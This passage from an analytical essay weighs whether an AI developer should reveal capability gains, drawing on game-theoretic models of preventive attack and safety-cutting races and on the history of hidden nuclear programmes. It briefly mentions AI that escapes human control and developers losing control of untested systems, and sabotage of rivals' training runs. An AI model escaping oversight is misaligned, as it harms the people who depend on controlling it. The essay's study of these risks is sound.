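A company that has automated its research is in the opposite position, since the same report would expose it. Suppose the rival keeps to its four-quarter rule but now learns the company's true stage in half of all quarters instead of never. The share of mistaken attacks falls from 48 to 9 percent, but the chance of an attack stays at about 85 percent because the rival now catches more companies that have advanced. A rival that attacked only on proof would never attack by mistake. But if its chance of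 learning the stage rose from 10 to 50 percent per quarter, the chance of an attack would rise from 47 to 82 percent.

The models therefore differ on how much visibility helps. In Debs and Monteiro's model, enough visibility prevents the investment and therefore the attack. In the version of Bas and Coe's model used here, the two states have no agreement limiting the programme and it costs its owner nothing to run, so the owner always continues, and better intelligence mainly helps the watcher judge when to attack. Bas and Coe even find cases in which better monitoring makes the programme more likely to succeed, because a watcher that learns the programme is still at an early stage gives it more time.

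Bas and Coe also compared the model with the record of real nuclear programmes. They relied mainly on American intelligence estimates of the time to a weapon, and counted a programme as near success if the lower end of the estimate was four years or less. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, they used 219 cases. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6 percent of cases where success was estimated to be near and 1.9 percent of the others. Governments were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when they thought success was near.

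This supports the claim that the estimated time to completion matters, but the worked examples exaggerate the absolute risk, since about 94 percent of the near-success cases passed without an attack. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a study of power shifts and interstate wars, finds that existing models predict too much war because they leave out how states keep updating uncertain estimates of future power. A state that sees a sudden chance to strike may doubt that the balance of power will shift as it fears. The study concludes that such opportunities threaten peace less than earlier theories suggested.

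Secrecy can calm a rival as well as frighten it. When an AI developer hides its results, a rival may be unsure whether the developer has advanced and whether an advance would matter. Doubt about whether there has been an advance feeds suspicion as the silence continues, while doubt about its importance gives the rival a reason to wait. No one can say in general which doubt will be stronger.

### Do the models fit AI?

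The first difficulty is deciding what counts as the investment. If it is building data centres, the chance of detection, *p*, is close to 1, and AI powers might be on the safe side of the cliff. If it is using them to automate AI research, *p* could be very low even when the rival has found every data centre.

Evidence about AI is also ambiguous, whereas the deterrer in Debs and Monteiro's model never gets a false alarm. Adding false alarms to the model removes the perfectly safe region. If the target never invested, the deterrer would know that every alarm was false and ignore it, so the target could invest without fear. Some hidden investment and some attacks must therefore remain. With the earlier values of *E*, *C* and *k*, a detection probability of 0.95 and a false alarm in 5 percent of innocent cases, the chance of an attack is about 8 percent, and 60 percent of the attacks are mistaken.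 Greater visibility no longer guarantees peace, but it is still worth having, since this chance of an attack is far lower than the 79 percent just short of the cliff in the original example.

Bas and Coe's model also assumes that everyone knows at once when a programme succeeds, because a nuclear state can test its weapon. An AI developer need not do anything equivalent to a test explosion. In the four-quarter example, the rival would also have to allow for a chance of about 15 percent that the company had already completed both stages without anyone noticing. It is unclear how the rival would respond. It might decide that an attack had become pointless, or regret having waited and lower its threshold for attacking the next time.

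AI also has civilian value, which weakens the deterrent in Debs and Monteiro's model, the risk that an attack will waste the money invested. A state that loses a secret bomb factory has nothing to show for the expense, but an AI company may have earned much of its money back from customers before any attack. If sales cover half the cost, *k* falls from 0.05 to 0.025 and the detection rate needed for peace rises from 0.9 to 0.95. A state whose rival detected 90 percent of investments would have been safe before, but would now face an 89 percent chance of attack. If sales covered the whole cost, no detection rate short of certainty would deter the investment, and the company would keep building, much as the programme does in Bas and Coe's model.

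Civilian value can also discourage an attack. A rival that buys the company's products, or expects to benefit from its medicines, would lose more by attacking, which raises *C*. It is hard to guess how much a government would care about such losses if it feared for its independence. These losses do not come up in most discussions of AI and preventive war.

Debs and Monteiro treat the target as a single actor that pays for the capability, gains the power and suffers the attack. In the United States, however, companies decide whether to automate research and what to disclose about it, while an attack would harm the whole country. A company that ignores most of that harm will take risks that its government would not. Patell and Guest think the separation between company and state matters less than it seems, partly because the government could buy strategic capabilities from companies that remain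 independent. That possibility explains why a rival would fear a company's work, but it doesn't give the company the government's reasons for caution. A threat that would deter the US government may have little effect on a company that doesn't expect China to carry it out.

In both models only one side is rising, whereas the United States and China are both improving their AI, so the relevant *E* is the change in the gap between them. If an American breakthrough would shift the balance by 0.5 and China expected its own progress to shift it back by 0.4, an attack would prevent a net loss of only 0.1. That is less than the 0.2 lost to war in the example, so China would not attack. It might attack if it underestimated its own progress or overestimated what the Americans had in reserve. Each state is both a target and a deterrer, so each has to worry about what the other infers from its silence.

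All of this concerns the power shift that a government perceives. If policymakers are as sceptical as Rendall and colleagues expect, *E* would be near zero and a laboratory's secrecy would not matter. They warn that such complacency could also lead states to underestimate the danger from AI that escapes human control.

Finally, neither model contains a penalty for lying. Debs and Monteiro's target makes no statements, so it can't issue a false denial, and the deterrer treats a hidden investment exactly as it would a publicly announced one. A real government that caught a company or a state understating its progress would probably draw conclusions about its intentions and stop believing its reassurances.

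The government would also learn that its intelligence service misses more than it had thought. Suppose it had believed that it detected half of all investments, so that when it found no sign of one, it still saw a 40 percent chance that a rival had invested. It then uncovers a project that it had missed for a year and lowers its estimate of that detection rate to 20 percent. If it still expects its rivals to invest as often as before, it now sees a 52 percent chance when it finds nothing, which in this example is enough to make it attack without further evidence. Any other country that its spies watch in the same way would look more dangerous too, including one that has built nothing.

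## Can openness make a race more dangerous?

A developer rushing to win an AI race can cause a disaster even if no rival attacks, for instance by losing control of a system it has not tested properly. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how far competitors would cut safety to win. They found that the danger can grow when competitors know more about each other's capabilities. This finding is the strongest formal argument for keeping an AI gain private.

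### A race in which caution costs speed

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is *x* − *s*, and the team with the best performance wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

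A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *η* if a rival's AI works, where *η* is the level of enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *η* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *η* is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues work out how much safety teams choose when none could do better by changing its choice alone. If each of two teams knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *η*), so weaker teams take bigger risks. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *η*. Neither value can exceed 1. With two teams and *η* = 0.8, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

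| Maximum capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0 | 27% | 35% |
| 4 | 0 | 7% | 19% |

Total ignorance of capabilities is safest, but it is hardly possible any more. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. A company whose experiments now take three days instead of a month knows a good deal about its own capability, and can only choose whether to tell others.

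Public information is the worst case in the lower two rows, where capability matters more than cutting corners. When capabilities are private, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When capabilities are public, the winner takes big risks whenever the two teams are close in capability, which happens more often than both being weak.

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. With five teams and *μ* = 2, the chance of disaster is about 60 percent whether capabilities are private or public. But if *μ* is high enough and capabilities are private, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak.

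### A close pair and a distant pair

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.2 and enmity is still 0.8. If capabilities are private, the leader chooses a safety level of 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67, whoever it is racing against, so the chance of disaster is 33 percent.

Now suppose capabilities are public and the rival's is 1.1. If the leader kept its safety level at 0.67, the rival could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.57. Winning would be worth about 0.57 to the rival, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.2 × 0.67, or 0.13. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety until the rival gains nothing by overtaking, which happens at 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. The rival would then have to cut its safety to 0.025 to win, and winning would be worth no more to it than the 0.025 it gets by losing. The chance of disaster has risen to 87.5 percent.

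If the rival has a capability of only 0.3, the leader can take every precaution. The rival could still win by cutting its safety below 0.1, but it prefers the 0.2 it gets when a careful leader succeeds. Publishing both capabilities therefore reduces the chance of disaster from 33 percent to zero.

### When the better team can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best performance always wins, but research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the model for two states by making the outcome a matter of probability. If the states' performances are *k*₁ and *k*₂, each again equal to *x* − *s*, the chance that state 1 wins is

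1 / [1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))].

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 55 percent of the time at *m* = 2 and 88 percent at *m* = 20.

Greater decisiveness makes it more tempting to cut corners. Two states that know they are equal each choose *s* = 2/(*ηm*), up to the maximum of 1. With *η* = 0.8, they take full precautions as long as *m* is 2.5 or less. Their safety falls to a half at *m* = 5 and a quarter at *m* = 10. A close race in public view is therefore dangerous only if a little extra speed is likely to win it.

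In this model, making capabilities public leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the benefit outweighs the harm unless decisiveness is high. In their main example, with *μ* = 1.44 and *η* = 0.9, public information becomes riskier than private information at about *m* = 6.

That threshold is lower than "high decisiveness" may suggest. At *m* = 6, the better performer still loses about a third of the time with a lead of 0.1, but wins 95 percent of the time with a lead of 0.5. With these numbers, the difference also disappears in the limit where the better performer always wins, because Armstrong and colleagues' formulas then put both risks at about 49 percent. The difference remains when capabilities can be higher, as in the bottom row of the table.

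Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both the winner and the loser run dangerous tests. The risk is then higher regardless of what the states know, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. AI development is more like this than like a race with one risky test at the end, since a company that comes second will have been running powerful systems all along.

The historical cases fit the model loosely. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was narrowly behind and hurried its own satellite programme. Its first attempt failed that December, but it succeeded in January. In the missile race of the same years, Khrushchev boasted of Soviet production without proving it. American planners believed the United States was far behind and built quickly, although by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four.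 These cases show that information can change a rival's speed. They are weaker evidence about safety, because neither rush ended in the kind of shared disaster the model describes.

The atomic bomb is a better example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials had a much clearer idea of what a bomb would require, and the United States greatly increased its spending. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though some of its physicists still worried about igniting the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown to be improbable. But the work had also become secret by then, so we can't separate the effects of decisiveness and secrecy in this case.

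### An accident and an attack

The disaster in these models is an accident that harms everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues explicitly set aside the possibility that a rival attacks to prevent a shift in power, so a competitor that falls behind in their model can only race or accept defeat. A disclosure that makes an accident less likely could therefore make an attack more likely.

In the distant pair, publishing the capabilities lets the leader slow down and take precautions, but the rival also learns that it is about to lose by a wide margin. In Debs and Monteiro's model, that could be a large enough power shift to provoke an attack. In the close pair, publication leads to reckless haste but gives the rival less reason to fear domination, because it may well win.

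A close race may still lead to an attack. The weaker state in the close pair expects a payoff of only 0.025, against 0.2 in the distant pair, because the race will probably end in disaster. If that state could sabotage the leader's project, it might do so to prevent the accident, one of the motives for sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

The accident argument also assumes that competitors could still become less cautious. If Kokotajlo is right that rivals are already racing about as fast as they can, an announcement cannot make them much more reckless.

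### Showing how carefully one is working

A developer can reveal how cautious it is as well as how capable. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), examines a race in which caution matters most. Two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Accelerating improves a country's chance of getting AGI first, but if either country does it, both face the added danger.

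Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and a country at the normal pace has a 20 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. If the shared harm from acceleration is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both then end up with an expected 50, although they would have had 60 each at the normal pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and knowing what the other country is doing doesn't solve it.

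If the shared cost is 40, knowing the rival's pace does help. A country whose rival keeps to the normal pace gets 60 by doing the same and 44 by accelerating. If its rival accelerates, it gets 20 by accelerating too and loses 4 by keeping to the normal pace. Each country therefore wants to match the other, and it will accelerate if it sees more than a 40 percent chance that the other is doing so. A careful country that hides its work could raise its rival's estimate above 40 percent and so lead the rival to accelerate.

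Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to share information and verify each other's commitments before they can cooperate. In the repeated version of their game, if one country cheats, the other can punish it by accelerating from then on, but it has to detect the cheating first. Abraham and colleagues do not calculate the effect of secrecy, because they assume that both countries have the same information about the risks and rewards.

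Armstrong and colleagues' case for secrecy has a similar weakness. As they mention in a footnote, secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement would need. A developer might partly avoid this problem by publishing its safety procedures while saying little about its capabilities. But outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the procedures were adequate without knowing what the system could do.

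### Which race is this?

The evidence from 2026 puts the United States and China somewhere between the close pair and the distant one. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. CAISI (2026), a US government centre that evaluates AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

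Test scores make the race look closer. Business Today (2026) quotes a Stanford report that called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. The state-run China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026) gave a figure of around 3 percent in October. A gap this small can be consistent with a lag of many months, because models released that far apart may score within a few percent of each other. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier systems at hacking, which matters more to a military planner than an average score.

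These comparisons all use AI models that outsiders can test. If the strongest internal American models are as far ahead as the employees who spoke to Mills said, full disclosure would reveal a wider gap than China now sees. The race models suggest that revealing this gap would ease the pressure on American companies to cut corners, but it is also the news most likely to alarm Beijing. Extreme hostility could cancel even that safety benefit. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, predicts that a moderately hostile laggard leaves risky technology alone unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in work by Stafford and others, a wider gap makes a race more dangerous when hostility is high.

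The gap also depends on what American companies release. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) attribute part of China's progress to American models, especially through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A company that publishes test results but withholds the model gives rivals information but nothing to distil, so it might reveal its lead while preserving it.

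American companies are closer to one another, and there are more competitors than a two-state model allows for. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and wants companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. The models would not predict this from close rivals acting alone, though Armstrong and colleagues allow that an agreement could stop the race to the bottom. But a favourable response commits a company to little, and Karpf doubts that the industry should be left to regulate itself.

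The decisiveness of the race is harder to judge. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slight advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. If it would not, small leads matter little and openness is the safer policy. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology builds on an existing one, as many new AI models do, and to rise as the goal comes into view. An intelligence explosion could raise it further, because a company a few weeks ahead could use its better AI to extend its lead.

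One announcement would then expose the invented company to both problems. A competitor three weeks behind might drop its safety tests to catch up, and a foreign government seven months behind might conclude that it could no longer catch up.

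## What happened when states hid nuclear programmes?

Several states hid nuclear weapons work from rivals who wanted to stop it. Their history offers some evidence of how often frightened governments attack and how often hiding a programme saves it from attack, which formal models cannot show. Attacks on such work have been rare. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, counts arguably three cases in which a state singled out nuclear sites: the Allied raids on a Norwegian heavy-water plant in the Second World War, Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Israel's strike on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. That count excludes covert sabotage and bombing during wider wars between the same states. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* also finds such attacks relatively rare,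 though governments have considered others. The United States considered attacking China's programme during the Cold War but did not.

### The Manhattan Project

After German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on it, for fear of helping Germany. A French group published anyway, but American journals began holding back papers in 1940. One withheld result was that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. A German physicist who tested less pure graphite got a discouraging result, and the German project came to depend on heavy water from Norway. American secrecy did keep a useful finding from a rival, though historians disagree about how much this set Germany back.

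Hiding the project's existence worked less well. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, so anyone who followed the subject could notice when the papers stopped. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* reports that he came across recent foreign journals in 1942 and found that they no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that Soviet research resume.

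Soviet spies had reported on the British and American bomb efforts before Flyorov made his famous deduction. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, they did so shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Until then, Moscow had assumed that nobody could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future. In February of that year the physicist Viktor Maslov had pleaded for a military programme in the *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), against strong criticism from leading scientists in Moscow. Physics alone had not persuaded the Kremlin, but the news that Britain and America were taking the idea seriously helped to do so. An AI developer trying to hide its progress faces the same difficulty, because knowing that a method works may be worth more to a rival than knowing the details.

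The Soviet Union responded to the secret American bomb project by spying on it and building its own bomb. It was fighting for survival beside the Americans and had no means of striking their laboratories. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* adds that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, thought atomic bombs relatively unimportant in a full-scale war. (The article also claims that Soviet agents got the missing information from the physicist Niels Bohr in November 1945. This is doubtful, because Bohr's answers added little to an official account that Washington had published in August.) Greater openness would probably have changed little for the Soviet Union, which had sources inside the project, but it might have helped Germany, which had no sources of comparable value.

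In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research, but the Allies did not know this. Norwegian commandos and then American bombers attacked the heavy-water plant in 1943, and it was late 1944 before captured papers convinced American investigators that no German bomb was near. The attacks were preventive, and the danger was much smaller than the Allies feared. The case is a poor guide to peacetime, however, because countries already at war have little to lose by bombing one more factory.

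After the war, the Americans knew that Stalin wanted a bomb but misjudged how soon he would have it. The CIA thought the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the most likely was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA repeated its forecast on 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

That mistaken forecast probably did not save the Soviet Union from attack. Bertrand Russell and some American officers favoured preventive war while the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but Truman's government was unwilling to start one, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. Still, a correct forecast would have given supporters of war a deadline to cite, while the wrong one made it seem that there was time. By the time the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had the bomb, the monopoly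 was already over, and Truman responded in January 1950 by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb.

### Osirak and the programme that replaced it

Iraq acquired the Osirak reactor openly. It bought the complex from France and placed it under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. But outsiders could not inspect Iraq's purpose. The political scientist Reid Pauly reconstructs the story from Iraqi records in *Sanctions with Inspectors*. Saddam Hussein said in a 1978 speech that the Arabs should have the capability to build a bomb, and in 1979, once in power, he told his scientists to explore the option.

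Israel tried to sabotage Iraq's nuclear programme before bombing it. After a cabinet meeting in 1978, officials were told to delay the programme by all possible means. Saboteurs attacked the reactor cores in southern France the next year and destroyed the Rome offices of an Italian supplier. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed the reactor in Iraq. Prime Minister Begin said afterwards that every future Israeli government would do the same in similar circumstances.

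Later evidence suggests that Begin's government misjudged the reactor's purpose, though not Saddam's ambitions. The Belfer Center brief concludes that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain the know-how for a better-suited reactor outside safeguards, if it ever obtained one, rather than to make plutonium for bombs. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises Braut-Hegghammer's finding that the political momentum behind a weapons option before the raid was "inconsistent at best".

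Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* finds that Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. According to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money. He also said that Iraq would bury future installations, and he told his team to avoid sensitive foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies.

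This secrecy meant doing without foreign suppliers, so Iraq had to give up the plutonium route and large-scale enrichment with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes. It made the most progress with a slower method that separates the isotopes with magnets, and first succeeded in January 1986. The raid therefore both strengthened Iraq's determination and slowed its work, and people who call it a success or a failure are usually counting only one of these effects.

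Iraq hid the new programme very well. Israeli intelligence began to hear of the secret enrichment in 1989, eight years after the raid. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later ran the IAEA, compared the agency of those years to a blindfolded policeman. The United States learned the programme's extent only after the Gulf War of 1991, and by then Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer and the historian Gudrun Harrer both think it would probably have had one in the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and brought on a war for other reasons.

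Israel bombed a visible, inspected Iraqi reactor that was poorly suited to making a weapon, and left alone a hidden programme that was far more dangerous. If Iraq had built the hidden programme's plants openly, it would have invited the second raid that Begin had promised. This is the strongest case for concealment in the nuclear record. But because Iraq had hidden the programme so successfully, it later found it very hard to convince anyone that it had stopped.

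### Why didn't Saddam prove that the weapons were gone?

The Security Council ended the Gulf War on terms that required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors check. Economic sanctions would stay until Iraq complied. Braut-Hegghammer (2023) described Iraq's response in a lecture based on captured records and the private papers of Iraqi officials. The weapons scientists advised telling the inspectors everything at once, because nobody could hide programmes with thousands of employees from people who could go anywhere. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's powerful son-in-law, overruled them and decided that Iraq would admit only what outsiders already knew.

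The plan failed within weeks. Inspectors photographed a convoy of 85 trucks leaving a military base with large equipment that was useful only in a nuclear weapons programme. In July 1991 Saddam ordered his officials to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret, without keeping proof. The Duelfer report of 30 September 2004 describes this. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the weapons after the 2003 invasion, wrote the report. One of Saddam's advisers told the group that the secret destruction had harmed Iraq as much as the decision to invade Kuwait.

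Iraq now had almost nothing to hide except evidence of its past nuclear work, which it went to great lengths to conceal. At Rashdiya, the former centrifuge laboratory, workers stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil and put up an exact replica without traces of enriched uranium. The engineer in charge, whom Pauly cites, at first thought Saddam wanted to restart the programme later, but by 1993 he saw the deceptions more as a reaction to foreign pressure.

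*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains why it was hard for Iraq to stop concealing. Further admissions showed that earlier declarations had been false, which made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. Harrer, quoted in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), gives the example of a single machine that the inspectors seemed to have forgotten. If Iraq had admitted to it, they would have asked what else it had failed to declare. Harrer adds that because the Iraqis hid their past intentions, others assumed they still had them.

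In August 1995 Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan and told inspectors and American intelligence what he knew. Iraq hurriedly released boxes of documents, which it had planted on his chicken farm so that he would take the blame. Nine years later, the CIA judged that the release had been a genuine attempt to come clean and that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, however, Western analysts concluded that Iraq was very good at deception, because it had armed bombs and missile warheads with biological agents without their suspecting it. Later inspections that found nothing therefore reassured them less.

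Iraq also had no assurance that honesty would be rewarded. Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said in March 1997 that her government did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The next year Congress made it American policy to remove Saddam. He told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and in August 1998 he stopped cooperating.

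Saddam let inspectors return in November 2002, under threat of war. They carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before leaving in March 2003. Saddam ordered full cooperation, but not all of his subordinates obeyed. Braut-Hegghammer found that ministers spent hours pleading with officials who thought the order was not genuine. Some staff had hidden centrifuge designs and other documents in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the government to fall.

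Iraq was also hiding things that had nothing to do with forbidden weapons. The Survey Group lists illegal purchases of conventional arms, records of human rights abuses and the whereabouts of Saddam, who feared that the inspectors would help American aircraft find him. The army also kept moving its equipment to protect it from cruise missiles, and Western intelligence services could not easily tell these movements from the concealment of chemical weapons. A suspicious rival may have similar difficulty with an AI company that guards its trade secrets, customers' data and staff's privacy.

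One explanation for why Saddam had not settled the matter earlier comes from the Duelfer report, which says he wanted Iran to think he might still have weapons of mass destruction. Its chapter *Regime Strategic Intent* names Iran as his main reason for wanting them at all. He had also let his own generals believe Iraq had a hidden capability, and they were shocked when he told them in December 2002 that it had none. "What can they discover, when we have nothing?" he asked his ministers that autumn, and some of them wondered whether he was telling the truth.

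Pauly finds no new evidence for the bluff against Iran and thinks that Iraqi officials mainly feared punishment if they confessed. His account draws on recordings that Saddam's government made of its own meetings, whereas much of the Duelfer report comes from interviews with prisoners worried about prosecution. This makes Pauly's account more credible for the 1990s, which the recordings cover best. The two motives are compatible, since Saddam could have feared both Iran and the inspectors.

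Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, adds another reason why Saddam took the risk. In December 1998 the United States had punished his defiance with four days of bombing. Schram argues that a state that is good at limited strikes may weaken its own threat of war, because the other side expects nothing worse. One of Saddam's closest colleagues told the Survey Group that, a few weeks before the invasion, he still expected only an air campaign. Deterrence by sabotage could have the same weakness, because a developer that expects its rival only to corrupt a training run may take risks it would avoid if it expected a war.

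The Survey Group found no stocks of forbidden weapons and concluded that at most a few militarily insignificant ones might have remained. By that measure the invasion was a mistaken attack, and Debs and Monteiro use it to illustrate their model. But the group also found that Saddam wanted to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended, so Washington was right about what he wanted even though it was wrong about what he had. Scholars also still dispute the motive for the war. In *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), the historian Joseph Stieb divides them into a school that stresses fear of weapons and terrorism and one that stresses the preservation of American dominance. If the second school is right, even complete openness about his weapons might not have prevented the invasion.

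Full disclosure in 1991, with inspectors watching the destruction, would still have been Saddam Hussein's best chance of avoiding the 2003 invasion, because it would have removed the main public argument for it. By late 2002 he was trying to prove that he no longer had banned weapons and equipment, after destroying the evidence of what had happened to them.

### Israel's undeclared arsenal

People who think concealment can keep the peace often point to Israel. It began building a reactor near the desert town of Dimona in the late 1950s, with French help. When foreigners asked about the site, officials gave innocent explanations, including that it was a textile plant. American intelligence identified the reactor site in 1960, and Prime Minister Ben-Gurion then told parliament that the reactor was for peaceful research. American scientists visited Dimona during the 1960s, but the Israelis never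 showed them the underground plant that separated plutonium.

In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding. Israel would neither test a nuclear weapon nor announce that it had any, and the United States would stop pressing it to give them up. Israel has kept to this ever since, neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons, though nearly every government believes it does.

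Israel's secrecy is much weaker than Iraq's was. It conceals the size and details of the arsenal but hardly conceals its existence, and it mainly affects what other governments have to do in public. An Egyptian president who only suspected that Israel had a bomb could leave the matter alone, whereas an official announcement would have made his own people and allies demand a response. The United States could avoid choosing between its ally and its policy against the spread of nuclear weapons.

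It is disputed whether the policy avoided provocation in its early years. In 1966 President Nasser of Egypt publicly threatened preventive war if Israel made a bomb, and in May 1967, during the crisis that led to the Six-Day War, Egyptian aircraft flew over the reactor at Dimona. The Israeli historian Avner Cohen argues that the flights made Israel's leaders fear an attack on the reactor and increased the pressure on them to strike first. On this view, the hidden programme contributed to the war mainly through Israel's own fear of attack.

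Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez go much further in *Foxbats over Dimona* (2007), arguing that the Soviet Union provoked the crisis so that it could destroy Israel's nuclear programme. Most historians have not accepted this, because the evidence is fragmentary and other causes explain a great deal: a false Soviet report that Israel was massing troops against Syria, Egypt's move into Sinai, and its closure of the strait leading to Israel's southern port. Dimona probably made a dangerous situation somewhat worse but is unlikely to have created it alone.

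Openly declaring Israel's nuclear programme would have been riskier in the mid-1960s than in the 1970s. Egypt's President Nasser had publicly committed himself to responding, Israel had few or no nuclear weapons to deter him, and Washington might have withdrawn its support. By the 1970s Israel was much better protected, and the benefits of silence were mostly diplomatic.

Israel's neighbours remained aware of its nuclear weapons despite its silence. Saddam complained in 1978 that Israel's nuclear monopoly allowed it to draw "red lines" for the Arabs. Israel has since used force against Iraq, Syria and Iran to preserve that monopoly. During the attack on Iran, Chellaney (2025) warned in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* that this policy could produce the Iranian bomb it was meant to prevent. That is a wartime opinion, but Iraq's behaviour after Osirak gives it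 some support.

### Two hidden sites that were found

Syria built a reactor in its eastern desert with North Korean help, inside an ordinary-looking building. Israel reportedly confirmed that it was a reactor in early 2007, after Israeli agents copied photographs from a Syrian official's computer. President Bush declined an Israeli request to bomb it, partly because American intelligence had found no plant for turning its fuel into weapons material. Israel destroyed the reactor alone on 6 September. Schram notes that Israel disabled Syrian air defences with a cyberattack, a capability that Syria probably did not know Israel had.

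After the raid, both governments kept quiet. Israel did not admit it until 2018, and Syria denied that there had been a reactor, cleared the ruins and did not retaliate. Israeli officials had hoped that silence would let President Assad do nothing without being humiliated. Secrecy about the attack therefore helped to prevent a war, although Syria had failed to keep the reactor secret. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor, and in 2025 it reported finding particles of processed uranium at another site suspected of being connected with the building.

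Iran built a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant only on 21 September 2009, apparently because it had learned that Western intelligence agencies knew about it. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France jointly denounced the plant. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to make fuel for a power station but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year.

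No state bombed Fordow at first. The Security Council imposed heavier sanctions on Iran in June 2010, and in 2015 Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium at Fordow for 15 years. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment there the following year. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, but it had no weapon that could reach Fordow. On 22 June American aircraft dropped their heaviest conventional bombs on it.

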